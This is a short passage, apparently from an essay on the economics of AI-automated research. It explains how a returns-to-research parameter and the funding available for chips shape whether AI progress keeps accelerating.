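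If AI does all the research and r is above 1, progress accelerates by itself and the budget mainly affects the date. If r is below 1, enough money might still get AI past human ability, but progress would keep accelerating only while each generation earned enough to pay for a much larger supply of chips. Investors could stop paying before AI passes human ability, as they do in the example where costs triple and revenue only doubles.
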